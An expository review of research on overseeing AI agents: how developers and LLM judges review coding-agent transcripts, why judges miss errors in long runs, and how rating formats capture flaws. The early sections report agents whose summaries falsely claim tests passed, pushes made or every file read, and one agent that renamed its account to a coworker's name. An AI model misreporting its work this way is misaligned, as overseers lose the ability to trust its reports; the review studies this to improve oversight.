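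Many reviewers never open the transcript. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at least weekly. Most of them rarely watched an agent work. When they reviewed the result, they often treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done, accepted passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed the agent's summary of its changes.

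Not everyone worked this way, and one developer approved every line. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same company, and they mostly gave agents small tasks, for which a quick look may be reasonable. The interviews can't show how common each habit is. But *I'm Not Reading All of That* (Catalan, Monderin and Dizon, 2026), a study of four software engineers, also found that engagement with a coding agent declined as the task went on.

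The flaws these reviewers can catch depend on what agents put in their summaries. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analyses 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. It compares each agent's plan with the actions recorded in its tool-call log and with its final report.

The average report referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions, mostly because the reports were short. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims, each of which could match only one action. Most of the omitted actions may have been routine. The study did not measure whether agents leave out important actions that a reviewer needs to know about, such as a command that switches off a password check.

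Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also had a language model use only the report to reconstruct the types of action in the log. Its average F1 score was 0.20. Brevity limits this score too, because five correct actions compared with a log of 59 would score only 0.16.

Readers can't identify troubled sessions by looking for incomplete reports. When developers later changed or removed code that the agent had written, the agent's report had omitted only about 1.6 percentage points more of its actions than usual.

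The researchers also tested whether a report resembles the plan more than the work. They reduced the plan, the log and the report to sequences of six action types, such as reading, writing and running commands, and calculated:

drift = (share of the report's sequence found in the plan) − (share of the report's sequence found in the log)

Each share is based on the longest sequence of actions that appears in the same order in both records, even if other actions come in between. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads the file and edits it twice, never runs the tests, and then reports that it read, edited and tested. All three reported actions match the plan, but only two match the log, so the drift is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33.

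The median drift was zero, so reports did not generally favour the plan. But drift increased as agents departed further from their plans, with a correlation of 0.55. Reports usually matched the work when an agent kept to its plan, but tended to resemble the plan more than the work when the agent abandoned it.

When the report matches the plan, a developer who compares only those two records can't tell whether the agent did what it planned or its report drifted back towards a plan it had dropped. The log can distinguish these cases. The evidence is fairly coarse, since it depends on only six types of action and on a language model to extract the plans and claims. It also covers only the 2,327 sessions that had a recognisable plan, a log and a report.

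Some of the agents' reports were plainly wrong. One agent wrote that all tests had passed, although it had searched the test files but never run them. Another reported pushing its changes to a shared repository, but the log contained no push command. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could not establish how common false claims were, because the language model they used to check the agents' claims was far too lenient. On a sample of 99 claims, it accepted 67%, while a human coder accepted 36%.

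In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured one kind of false claim more reliably. They asked agents based on 12 models to review collections of files, such as the code for a payments service. They counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line that appeared only in that file. Agents still left at least one file unread in 68% of 1,140 runs.

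In 53% of those incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed to have read everything. In another 28%, it did not mention the gap. These figures apply to file reviews and depend partly on how an automated judge interpreted the agents' claims, so they are not a general rate of false reporting. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had covered every file.

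A reviewer could catch this kind of false claim by comparing the files in the log with the files the agent was supposed to read. To catch others, the reviewer has to examine the work itself. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that reported fixing the set-up of a database with missing tables, but the set-up routine discarded every database command it was supposed to run. A reviewer who checked only that the agent had edited the code would have found nothing wrong.

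## Why automated judges miss errors in long transcripts

Because few people read whole transcripts, developers often give the job to a language model. An automated judge doesn't stop at the agent's summary, but it can still miss most of the errors in a long run. There are four main reasons:

- It never receives the evidence that something is wrong.
- The transcript is too long for it to read in one go, or to use well.
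- It can't reliably tell a mistake from a harmless attempt that led nowhere.
- It blames the step where a problem became visible instead of the earlier step that caused it.

### The TRAIL benchmark

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models find errors in 148 realistic transcripts from two kinds of task. In one, a team of agents answered questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web research. In the other, a single agent repaired software from SWE-bench. The researchers gave the software agent extra rules, such as limits on how much text it could print, partly to provoke more errors.

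Four annotators with experience in software engineering and debugging went through every model call and tool call in order. For each error, they recorded the span, category, evidence and severity. They found 841 errors, an average of 5.7 per transcript, in 575 of the 1,987 spans. Annotating a transcript took 30 to 40 minutes, and four rounds of checking by machine-learning researchers added about 80 minutes.

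Deshpande and colleagues examined agreement on 63 transcripts and regard it as high, because the checkers changed between 5% and 6% of the spans. A low rate of changes is weaker evidence of agreement than matching labels from two people working independently, because a checker who sees an existing label may accept it. Most spans also contained no error, which makes them easy to agree on.

Eight models then had to list every error in each transcript, choosing from about 20 categories. Joint accuracy counts an answer only if it gives the right category at the right location. The table shows five of the models.

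| Model | Category F1, web research | Location accuracy, web research | Joint accuracy, web research | Joint accuracy, software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.39 | 55% | 18% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.34 | 37% | 10% | 0% |
| o3 | 0.30 | 54% | 9% | Transcripts too long |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.25 | 20% | 5% | Transcripts too long |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.22 | 11% | 3% | 0% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best joint accuracy across the two sets, at 11%. All of these models are now old, but *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) found that the best of seven newer models named the decisive step in only 17% of long software runs.

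The judge's joint accuracy of 11% understates how many errors it located, because an error counts only if the judge gets both its location and its category right. On web research, Gemini 2.5 Pro often found the right place but chose a different category from the annotators. Some categories overlap, so this isn't always a serious mistake. For example, an agent that keeps calling the same tool could be labelled as wasting resources or as forgetting its earlier calls.

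Nearly every model scored zero on the category of context handling failures, which includes forgetting important information from earlier in the run. The models did better on unsupported statements, which a reader can sometimes recognise from a single step. This suggests that judges have more trouble with flaws that show only when steps are compared. But Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.70 on spotting agents that had strayed from their goal, which also requires comparing distant parts of a transcript. Some categories also had very few examples.

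### Evidence the judge never receives

An automated judge can't detect that an answer contradicts a document it hasn't seen. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a user who asked how much it costs to add a second floor to a house. An AI system retrieved three passages and replied that they did not contain the answer. A judge that saw only this careful reply approved it in all three attempts. When the judge also received the passages, it identified a price range per square foot in one of them.

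To measure the effect, Kumar and colleagues had three models judge 1,100 claims, with and without the document that each claim was supposed to follow. Balanced accuracy was 57% to 59% without the document and 78% to 80% with it, where guessing scores 50%. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. Even so, the worst judge with the document did much better than the best judge without it, which suggests that paying for a better model is a poor substitute for providing the relevant document.

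A judge without the evidence can also flag too much. In a test on news summaries, one judge working without the original article flagged 93% of the faulty sentences and 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged 84% of the faulty sentences and only 31% of the correct ones, so the main benefit in this test was fewer false alarms.

Extra material can make a judge less accurate. When the judge received a document that belonged to a different question, its false alarms rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. Even adding a good human-written summary next to the news article as an example lowered balanced accuracy from 77% to 62%, apparently because the judge flagged anything the example had left out. An example answer did help on questions with only one correct answer. But there are usually many acceptable ways to complete an agent's task, so a judge given one successful run for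 comparison might wrongly flag an agent that took another route.

A judge may miss an agent's error because it can't see the relevant company policy, earlier instruction or tool output. Kumar and colleagues point out that standard judge prompts have no place for the agent's policy or its tool calls. Mohammadi (2026) shows in *trajectory-judge* that a judge that sees only the request and the final reply cannot detect a fault that leaves the reply unchanged.

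Judges may not need much of the source. In one experiment, Kumar and colleagues gave the judge only the three sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the source on average. The judge caught 98% as many errors as it did with the full source, with slightly more false alarms. Selecting the right sentences is probably much harder in a transcript, because an instruction to contact nobody outside the company may share few words with the email that breaks it 148 steps later.

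Poorly informed judges can also make a system worse if it acts on their feedback. In one test, a model's answers met 84% of the requirements in its instructions. After the model revised them using feedback from a judge that had not seen the instructions, they met only 70%. Telling the model to revise its answers without feedback raised the figure from 84% to 87%. A judge that sees none of the instructions is an extreme case, but one that saw the user's request without the detailed requirements lowered the figure nearly as much.

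All of these experiments used short texts such as answers and summaries, so the effects may differ in size for transcripts. Some evidence suggests that a judge with the full transcript would often have the information it needs to catch the error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, the transcript contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in most of those cases no agent acted on it. However, a language model annotated the runs, and it may have missed evidence in the same way that judges do.

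### Transcripts that are too long to read or use well

Some transcripts are too long to fit in a judge's context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can take in at once. In TRAIL, the software transcripts averaged more than 600,000 tokens, and the longest web research transcript had about 7.5 million. Three of the eight models could not take in the software transcripts at all. These transcripts were raw log files, which contain technical details as well as the agent's own text, so removing those details would help them fit.

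Even when a transcript fits in the judge's context window, the judge may not use all of it well. Deshpande and colleagues found that models scored lower on longer transcripts. Length had a correlation of −0.38 with location accuracy and −0.29 with joint accuracy, so it accounts for about 14% and 8% of the variation, respectively. Some of this may be due to difficulty rather than length, since agents tend to produce longer transcripts when a task is going badly, and the correlations can't separate the two.

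Software can cut off part of a transcript to make it fit within a judge's input limit. Qi and colleagues compared this with summarising older steps and keeping the current one in full. Their system found the decisive step in 24% of software runs when it used the summaries and in 15% when it used cut-off transcripts. The runs averaged 120 steps.

The difference was even larger for customer-service runs averaging 29 steps, where accuracy fell from 53% to 20%. The same model scored 43% when it simply read a transcript cut in the same way and gave an answer, so lost text can't explain the whole drop. The full system probably depends more on a good record of earlier steps because it checks each new step for conflicts with them.

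### Harmless exploration and real mistakes

Agents often have to try things that don't work. If a judge objects to every failed attempt, it will raise many false alarms, but if it accepts them all, it will miss agents that are stuck or careless. Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, tested whether judges can tell the difference. Their benchmark has 1,000 transcripts, made by running five models on 200 tasks, and 8,509 steps that people labelled by hand. Each step has one of three labels:

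| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | Correct, and moves the task forward | The agent reads a tool's output correctly |
| 0 | Reasonable, but has little effect | The agent tries a valid web page that fails to load |
| −1 | Wrong or harmful | The agent invents evidence or keeps repeating a failed action |

Under an *error-propagation rule*, every later step that depends on a mistake also gets the label −1, until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to an unrelated part of the task. For example, if an agent misreads a hotel price at step 3 and uses the wrong price in steps 4 and 5, all three steps get −1.

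Two experts labelled each transcript independently and agreed on 89.1% of steps (kappa 0.767). The experts could see labels suggested by three language models, which might have influenced them. To check, Fan and colleagues had other people relabel 100 transcripts without the suggestions. The new labels matched the originals on 84% of steps, so any influence was probably small.

Fan and colleagues then tested 20 models as judges. Gemini 3 Flash did best when it reasoned before answering, labelling 81.6% of steps correctly. But it correctly located the first error in only 65.8% of transcripts. Even that figure slightly overstates its ability to locate errors, because it includes transcripts with no errors, which the judge gets right by flagging nothing.

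Fan and colleagues examined the mistakes of two models, Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-30B, and found that both approved too many steps by labeling them +1. The models had the most trouble labeling neutral steps, and often counted harmless exploration as progress. They also approved some steps that were wrong, which is the more dangerous mistake for an overseer.

Judges also sometimes rejected correct steps because of rules that did not exist. A judge told to be stricter might therefore catch more errors but also reject more correct steps.

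Neutral steps may be hard to judge because their value often depends on what happens before and after them. A search that finds nothing looks useless until the agent uses the result to rule something out. Trying a broken link once is reasonable, but trying it ten times in the same way is a mistake.

Real mistakes can also turn out to be harmless. Qi and colleagues had three annotators look for every mistake in 50 failed runs. They found 381, nearly eight per run, but only one in each run was decisive. The agents later repaired 62% of the other 331, and another 7% had no further effect. In one example from that 7%, an agent miscounted four search results as two, but nothing it did later depended on the number.

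Whether a judge should report a mistake that the agent later repaired depends on what the review is for. Someone who wants to know why a run failed can ignore it, but someone checking for unsafe behaviour may want to know that an agent deleted a customer's files, even if it restored them afterwards.

### Visible symptoms and earlier causes

Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner" instead of looking for Alex in the company directory. It then sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. A judge reading this transcript would easily notice the waiting, but the run had gone wrong much earlier.

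Automated judges sometimes mistake a later effect of an error for its cause. In *AGENTTRACE*, Wang (2026) planted errors in 550 short artificial transcripts and asked GPT-4 to find the original cause, which it did 68.5% of the time. In one transcript, a coding agent wrote a faulty comparison at step 3, which made a test fail at step 5, and GPT-4 identified step 5 as the cause. GPT-4 is an old model, and the transcripts had at most 15 steps, so the percentage is weak evidence of how current judges handle long runs.

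*TrajAudit* (2026) presents a system for diagnosing failed coding agents. When the system named the wrong step, it chose a later one 81% of the time, with an average delay of 14.5 steps. Chance explains part of this, because if the real error is at step 10 of 100, about nine in ten of the possible wrong answers come after it.

How accuracy varies with an error's position is better evidence. The system found 19% to 26% of errors in the first fifth of a run, depending on the model it used, but 54% to 57% of those near the middle. *TrajAudit* suggests that early errors are hard to find because they have little correct work before them for comparison. An agent that starts with a bad plan may follow it consistently, so the transcript never visibly changes from right to wrong.

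This matters because many errors occur far from their symptoms. In the runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the original error typically came 18% of the way through, and the typical gap before the visible failure was 67% of the run, or about 20 steps in a 30-step run. They report that *Failure as a Process* (2026) also found that errors usually start early and become visible much later. In that study of 1,794 coding-agent transcripts, two people checked every label.

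Not all tasks follow this pattern. In Qi and colleagues' customer-service and software runs, the decisive errors often came in the middle or later, because the agents spent the early steps gathering information. Some of the disagreement may come from how researchers define the error that caused a failure, since Wang and colleagues placed it earlier than the human annotators had in 37 of 88 runs.

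If a judge identifies the symptom instead of the cause, it matters little when the judge only has to say whether a run failed. It matters more when a developer uses the judge's answer to fix the agent. For the agent that renamed its account, a developer who looked only at the symptom might limit how long the agent waits for replies. The agent would then give up sooner, but it could still rename accounts.

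### Whether longer transcripts are harder to judge

All four problems could get worse as a transcript grows, and many results show lower accuracy on longer runs. Qi and colleagues asked seven models to identify the decisive step in failed runs from several benchmarks, and the table gives the range of their scores. The last column shows roughly how often a random guess would be right.

| Type of run | Average steps | Models' accuracy | Random guess |
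|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering by teams of agents | 9 | 29% to 47% | 11% |
| Web research | 29 | 20% to 35% | 3% |
| Customer service | 29 | 42% to 53% | 3% |
| Online shopping | 52 | 14% to 32% | 2% |
| Simulated household tasks | 60 | 9% to 19% | 2% |
| Software repair | 120 | 7% to 17% | 1% |

Accuracy was lowest on the longest runs, but length can't explain all of the differences. Models did better on customer service than on question answering, although the customer-service runs were three times as long, and much better than on web research, where runs were about the same length as in customer service. Naming one exact step is also harder when there are more steps to choose from, even for a judge that understands long and short transcripts equally well.

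Comparing long and short runs within a benchmark is fairer. On the longest quarter of transcripts from each of Fan and colleagues' four sources, the judges' accuracy was 4 to 13 percentage points lower in labelling steps and 11 to 22 points lower in finding the first error. Some of the larger drop may have come from the scoring. Failed runs were usually longer, so the judge could score an easy point for finding no errors on fewer of the long transcripts. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy was fairly stable when it reasoned first but fell substantially when it did not.

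Two other studies used a collection of failed runs called Who&When. The system in *DeFA* (2026) found the exact step where the error occurred in 46% of runs with 11 to 32 steps, but in only 17% of those with 33 to 130. The collection combines short runs from one type of agent team with longer runs from another, so the two groups probably differed in more than length. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) analysed the two types separately, using a small model as the judge. It found no clear relationship between accuracy and length among the shorter runs, but the judge had particular difficulty finding the exact step in the very long ones.

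Researchers have also found that models screening coding transcripts for dangerous actions miss more of them as the transcripts grow.

Length has a less consistent effect when judges assess long documents. For *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected reports, stories and other texts averaging about 9,250 tokens. Most of the tests compared a judge's preferences with those of human experts. The best judge agreed with the experts 67% of the time, and average agreement across all models and set-ups was 56%.

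Chen and colleagues then divided each of their six datasets into quarters by length and tested four strong judges. Accuracy generally fell with length for one set of research reports, for scientific surveys and for long pieces of reasoning. For another set of research reports, it was highest in the second-shortest quarter. Medical reviews showed no clear pattern, and some judges did better on longer pieces of creative writing. The odds of guessing correctly between two texts stay the same as the texts grow, so these results avoid one of the problems with exact-step accuracy. But a finished document differs from a transcript, in which one wrong action may matter more than everything else.

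Some long documents misled automated judges by looking thorough. In one case, a user wanted to simulate an electric field around a catalyst whose orientation was uncertain. The 12,000-token response covered the software in detail but gave only a few sentences to the uncertain orientation. An automated judge gave it 9.3, compared with 5.9 from the human experts. People who trust an agent because its process looks sensible make a similar mistake.

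The order in which a judge receives two long texts can also change its verdict. Chen and colleagues swapped the order and counted how often each judge reversed its choice. For creative writing, the most consistent judge did so on 11% of pairs and the least consistent on 79%. For medical reviews, the figures ranged from 21% to 56%. A developer can detect this by running each comparison in both orders.

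Kumar and colleagues tested the effect of length alone by hiding the document a judge needed among two, five or ten irrelevant ones, which added text without changing the task. The share of errors the judge caught fell by only 2 to 5 percentage points. Length alone may therefore do less harm than other features of long runs, such as having more mistakes to sort through and evidence that is further apart. But ten extra documents are far less text than the 600,000 tokens of a typical software transcript in TRAIL, and the effect could be larger at that scale.

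## Rating scales, pairwise comparison and error marking

A rater who notices a flaw can report only what the evaluation allows. Depending on the evaluation, raters score each output on a short scale, choose the better of two outputs, or mark every error where it occurs. These formats record different information about a flaw spread across time, and they may also affect whether a rater notices it.

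### What each format records

A Likert rating is a score for one output on a short ordered scale, such as 1 to 5. *MSBench* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used such scales for videos made of several shots and described what each point meant. For technical quality, a 4 means that the video is clear and stable apart from "a few small, brief, or local defects". That description would fit a video with a sixth finger that appears for a fifth of a second or one with a small smudge that stays on screen throughout. Someone who sees only the 4 can't tell which defect the video had or when it appeared.

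Using a separate scale for each kind of problem recovers some of this information. On one of the eleven scales, raters judge whether people and objects stay the same from shot to shot. A video gets a 3 if something keeps its identity but clearly changes in one key respect, so a video in which a red mug reappears blue after a cut would get about a 3. This scale also prompts raters to look for a relational flaw, which a general question about quality does not.

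In a pairwise comparison, the rater picks the better output instead of scoring each one on a scale. If two clips play one after the other, the rater has to remember the first while judging the second. Playing them together avoids that but divides the rater's attention, so someone watching the left clip could easily miss a sixth finger that appears briefly in the right one. *VibeVideoBench* (2026), which tests agents that make videos by writing code, uses two synchronized players.

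An ordinary comparison also can't distinguish two good clips from two bad ones. *VibeVideoBench* adds a "both bad" option for this reason, but its raters never saw the cases in which an agent failed to produce a video. Their ranking of nine systems had a correlation of 0.98 with the benchmark's own ranking based only on the videos that existed. When the benchmark counted each missing video as zero, the correlation fell to 0.77, and one system dropped from fourth place to seventh.

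Error marking preserves the most detail. Annotators for GeneVA and DeeptraceReward could record what was wrong, where it was and when it happened. But they had to find and describe each flaw, which takes longer than giving a score.

Some flaws also have no obvious place for a mark. In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) had people highlight errors in translated text and added a special tag for missing words, which can't be highlighted. A football that vanishes mid-kick in a video poses the same problem. A relational flaw needs two linked marks, because a single box around the blue mug would mark a frame that looks fine.

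### Turning comparisons into a ranking

Counting wins is a poor way to rank models if some of them face stronger opponents than others. The Bradley-Terry model allows for this by giving each model a strength, p, and assuming that:

P(i beats j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

Software then finds the strengths that best fit the observed choices. A model with a strength of 2 should beat one with a strength of 1 about 67% of the time.

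This formula has no place for ties. The Rao-Kupper extension adds a tie parameter, θ, which is at least 1:

P(i wins) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + θpⱼ)

P(j wins) = pⱼ / (θpᵢ + pⱼ)

P(tie) = pᵢpⱼ(θ² − 1) / [(pᵢ + θpⱼ)(θpᵢ + pⱼ)]

With strengths of 2 and 1 and a θ of 1.5, the results are:

- win: 2 / (2 + 1.5) = 57%
- loss: 1 / (3 + 1) = 25%
- tie: 2 × 1.25 / (3.5 × 4) = 18%

If θ is 1, there are no ties and the formulas reduce to Bradley-Terry. A larger θ means two models have to differ more before raters can tell them apart.

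A θ of about 1.5 is realistic. In *Motion Attribution for Video Generation* (2026), 17 people chose which of two generated videos had better motion. The new method won 46.9% of its comparisons with one baseline, tied 20.0% and lost 33.1%, which implies a θ of 1.5 and a strength 1.3 times the baseline's. Against a weaker baseline, it won 74.1%, tied 12.3% and lost 13.6%, which implies the same θ but a strength 4.3 times the baseline's. The raters needed about the same difference to notice one in both cases, but ties were less common in the second because the methods differed more.

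Huang and colleagues used a simpler approach, counting each tie as half a win for each side. In the worked example, this gives the stronger model 66% of the wins, almost the same as the 67% from the basic formula, so the choice of approach will seldom change the rankings. The Rao-Kupper model is more useful for predicting how often raters will see no difference.

Both models measure only relative quality. The probabilities depend only on the ratios between strengths, so they stay the same if every strength doubles. If every generator started producing twice as much flicker, the ranking could stay the same.

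### A standard procedure based on comparison

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Human Evaluation Protocol for Text-to-Video Models*, proposed T2VHE, a standard way for people to evaluate video generators. They surveyed 89 video generation papers and found that 44 used only automatic metrics. Of those that used human raters, nearly 70% relied on comparisons, and 17 used three- or five-point scales.

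T2VHE uses comparisons because, according to Zhang and colleagues, absolute scores are harder to give and produce noisier results. They cited earlier work for this claim but did not test it themselves. Their experiment tested different groups of annotators, but every group made comparisons, so it can't show that comparison is more reliable than rating for video.

The experiment used 200 prompts and five older generators, including Gen2 and Pika. Annotators answered six questions about each pair of videos. For the one on temporal quality, they judged which video was more consistent and flickered less. Untrained annotators from the laboratory received only short definitions, while trained ones also studied guidelines and worked examples. Each condition had five annotators. The table gives their agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa.

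| Question | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|
| Video quality | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| Temporal quality | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Motion quality | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Match to the prompt | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Ethical standards | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Overall preference | 0.20 | 0.28 |

Agreement was higher on every question with training, but still low. On temporal quality, training also raised the laboratory annotators' agreement with experienced workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, from 0.13 to 0.34. The workers' agreement among themselves was 0.37.

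Zhang and colleagues think the untrained annotators disagreed mainly because they interpreted the questions differently. The experiment did not measure how many flaws anyone missed.

Comparisons also become expensive as the number of models grows. Comparing every pair among five models takes 10 judgements per prompt, and among nine models it takes 36, whereas scoring each video once takes only five or nine. T2VHE reduces the number in several steps:

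1. Annotators first judge 200 pairs, chosen because automatic metrics gave the videos similar scores.
2. Software estimates each model's strength with the Rao-Kupper model.
3. It then skips some of the remaining pairs at random, and is more likely to skip a pair when the two models differ greatly in strength.
4. The evaluation ends once the ranking has stopped changing.

Annotators judged an average of 1,068 pairs this way instead of 2,000, or 47% fewer, and produced a consistent ranking. Rating every video once would still take fewer judgements (1,000), each involving one video instead of two.

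Skipping pairs would also be a poor choice for someone looking for flaws. Most of the skipped pairs included Gen2, because it was clearly the strongest model. Annotators therefore had fewer chances to find rare flaws in videos from the model people were most likely to choose.

### Ratings and comparisons in MSBench

Huang and colleagues used ratings and pairwise comparisons to check their automatic scores for 14 video generators. Five annotators rated 780 videos, each on some of the eleven scales. Three annotators compared 540 pairs of videos, choosing the better one overall or answering that the two were about the same. They had to play both videos to the end before answering. All the annotators were computer vision researchers.

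To measure agreement, Huang and colleagues had all three annotators judge 30 of the pairs. The annotators were unanimous on 19, and kappa was 0.36. For the ratings, Huang and colleagues report an *intraclass correlation* (ICC), roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between videos rather than disagreement between raters. The two least reliable scales had ICCs of 0.68 and 0.76.

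These numbers make ratings look about twice as reliable as comparisons. But the ICCs describe the average of five people's scores, and averaging cancels much of the disagreement. The reliability of one rater follows from the reliability of an average of k raters:

ICC for one rater = ICC for the average / [k − (k − 1) × ICC for the average]

An average-of-five ICC of 0.76 corresponds to a single-rater ICC of 0.76 / (5 − 4 × 0.76), or about 0.39. The table applies the same formula to several scales.

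| What annotators rated | Average of five raters | One rater |
|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic quality | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Background stays the same across shots | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| Physical plausibility | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| People and objects stay the same across shots | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Faces stay the same across shots | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Cuts come at the requested times | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Transitions are of the requested type | 0.97 | 0.87 |

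The single-rater ICC of 0.39 is close to the kappa of 0.36, but even these two numbers are not directly comparable. Kappa counts only exact matches between answers, while an ICC treats a 3 and a 4 as closer than a 1 and a 5. The ratings were also about particular features, and the comparisons were about overall quality. MSBench therefore can't show which format is more reliable.

Raters agreed well on the scales for when a cut happened and what kind of transition it was, since they could check the video against a script. They agreed much less about whether a background had stayed the same, where they had to decide for themselves which changes mattered. Some judgements about time are evidently more reliable than others, and a precise question with a clear reference helps.

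Huang and colleagues also measured how well people and an automatic score predict an annotator's choice between two videos. When two annotators both had a preference, they chose the same video 77% of the time. The automatic score picked the annotator's preferred video 67% of the time. The human figure comes from only 74 pairs of answers about the 30 shared video pairs, so it could easily be ten points too high or too low. People may predict these choices better than the automatic score does, but the margin is uncertain.

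Overall preferences may also depend very little on relational flaws. Huang and colleagues calculated weights for four groups of automatic scores to predict the annotators' choices. Motion and fidelity to the script each got a weight of 0.41, visual quality 0.10 and consistency across shots 0.08. These weights are imprecise, since equal weights ranked the systems just as well and the automatic consistency scores are imperfect. But a rater could easily notice that a mug has changed colour and still prefer that clip for its livelier motion. Asking raters specifically about consistency would be a safer way to detect such flaws.

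### Mixing formats

Zhou, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *AVGen-Bench*, chose a format for each kind of flaw in generated videos with sound. Ten expert raters scored the text that appeared in a video as good, OK or poor. In a comparison, two videos that both contained gibberish might have tied, which would have hidden that both had failed. The raters also scored whether music had the requested pitch. For faces, speech, physics and the overall match to the prompt, they compared two videos.

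| What raters judged | Format | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Writing in the video | Score | 0.91 |
| Pitch of music | Score | 0.32 |
| Consistency of faces | Comparison | 0.85 |
| Speech | Comparison | 0.93 |
| Physical plausibility | Comparison | 0.85 |
| Overall match to the prompt | Comparison | 0.89 |

Raters judged each kind of flaw in only one format, so these results can't show whether they would have agreed less about faces if they had scored them. The low kappa for pitch probably has little to do with the format. Nearly every model failed badly at pitch, so the ratings clustered at the bottom of the scale, which tends to lower kappa.

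Agreement also varies widely among pairwise comparisons. Kappas were 0.85 or more in AVGen-Bench, but 0.36 in MSBench. The two benchmarks differed in their questions, their raters and how close the compared videos were. Any of these differences could affect agreement more than whether raters score videos or choose between them.

*A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026) had annotators both rate videos and compare them. When the ratings clearly favoured one video but the comparison favoured the other, the ratings decided the result. This is reasonable because each video had five independent annotations, and an average is less affected by one person's mistake. But the ratings could also override a comparison that revealed a real flaw, if the raters had missed it.

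### Controlled tests on translations

Machine translation researchers have compared formats more directly. Reading a translation is somewhat like checking a short transcript, since the error may be a single word in an otherwise good passage. It is less like watching a video, because the text stays on the page.

The usual format for detailed evaluation is *Multidimensional Quality Metrics* (MQM). Annotators highlight each error, assign it a category such as style or accuracy, and label it minor or major. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways for professional translators to judge translations: ordinary MQM, MQM with two translations side by side, and choosing the better of two translations without marking errors. The same three people judged each translation in all three ways.

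| | MQM, one at a time | MQM, side by side | Choice only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement (alpha), Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Agreement (alpha), English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ties, Chinese to English | 7% | 17% | 19% |
| Ties, English to German | 7% | 12% | 16% |

Agreement here is about which translation was better or whether the two tied. Choosing the better translation without marking errors improved agreement by at most 0.02, which is weak support for the belief that comparisons are much more reliable. The largest gain came from marking errors side by side, and only for English to German. But Song and colleagues estimate that choosing without marking errors costs about a third less than ordinary MQM.

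Their most useful result for oversight concerns errors that appeared in both translations of a text. Translators should mark such an error both times. When they saw one translation at a time, they marked these errors consistently in only 27% of cases for Chinese to English and 45% for English to German. When they saw the two translations side by side, the figures rose to 68% and 79%. Some of the inconsistency may come from highlighting slightly different words, but the results also suggest that professionals often overlook or excuse an error that they mark elsewhere.

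Consistency also rose for pairs of translations that the translators had not seen side by side, from 27% to 47% and from 46% to 64%. Song and colleagues suggest that making comparisons sharpened the translators' standards. However, the translators did the ordinary MQM in 2023 and the other two tasks in 2024, so an extra year of experience could also have contributed.

Seeing translations side by side may have revealed new errors too. The translators marked more major accuracy errors in Chinese-to-English translations in this format. Song and colleagues checked 50 passages from one translation system and found that the translators had not marked many of these errors in the earlier round.

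Seeing two outputs together may help video raters less than it helps translation raters. Two translations of a sentence often share most of their words, so a difference can lead the reader to an error. Two generated clips of a woman pouring tea may show different women, teapots and kitchens, so a sixth finger would be one of many differences. Side-by-side viewing seems more promising for two edits of the same clip.

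### Faster error marking and what it misses

Kocmi and colleagues tested a lighter format, Error Span Annotation, on translations from English to German. Raters highlight errors and label them as minor or major, but don't categorize them by type. They then give the passage a score from 0 to 100 with their marks still visible, so they are less likely to forget an error when they choose the score.

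The researchers compared the resulting ranking of 12 translation systems and one human translator with a ranking from an earlier, high-quality MQM project. Error Span Annotation put 94.9% of the pairs in the same order, as did a new round of MQM. The match was weaker when raters gave scores without first marking errors.

The numbers of errors that raters marked tell a different story.

| Raters and format | Errors marked per passage |
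|---|---|
| Error Span Annotation, first group | 0.45 |
| Error Span Annotation, second group | 1.00 |
| New round of MQM | 0.53 |
| Earlier MQM project | 3.37 |

The two MQM projects used essentially the same format, but one group marked more than six times as many errors as the annotators in the new round. Kocmi and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences between the annotators. If most of the extra marks are correct, the new round's annotators missed most of the errors and still ranked the systems almost identically. A good ranking is therefore little evidence that raters are catching individual flaws.

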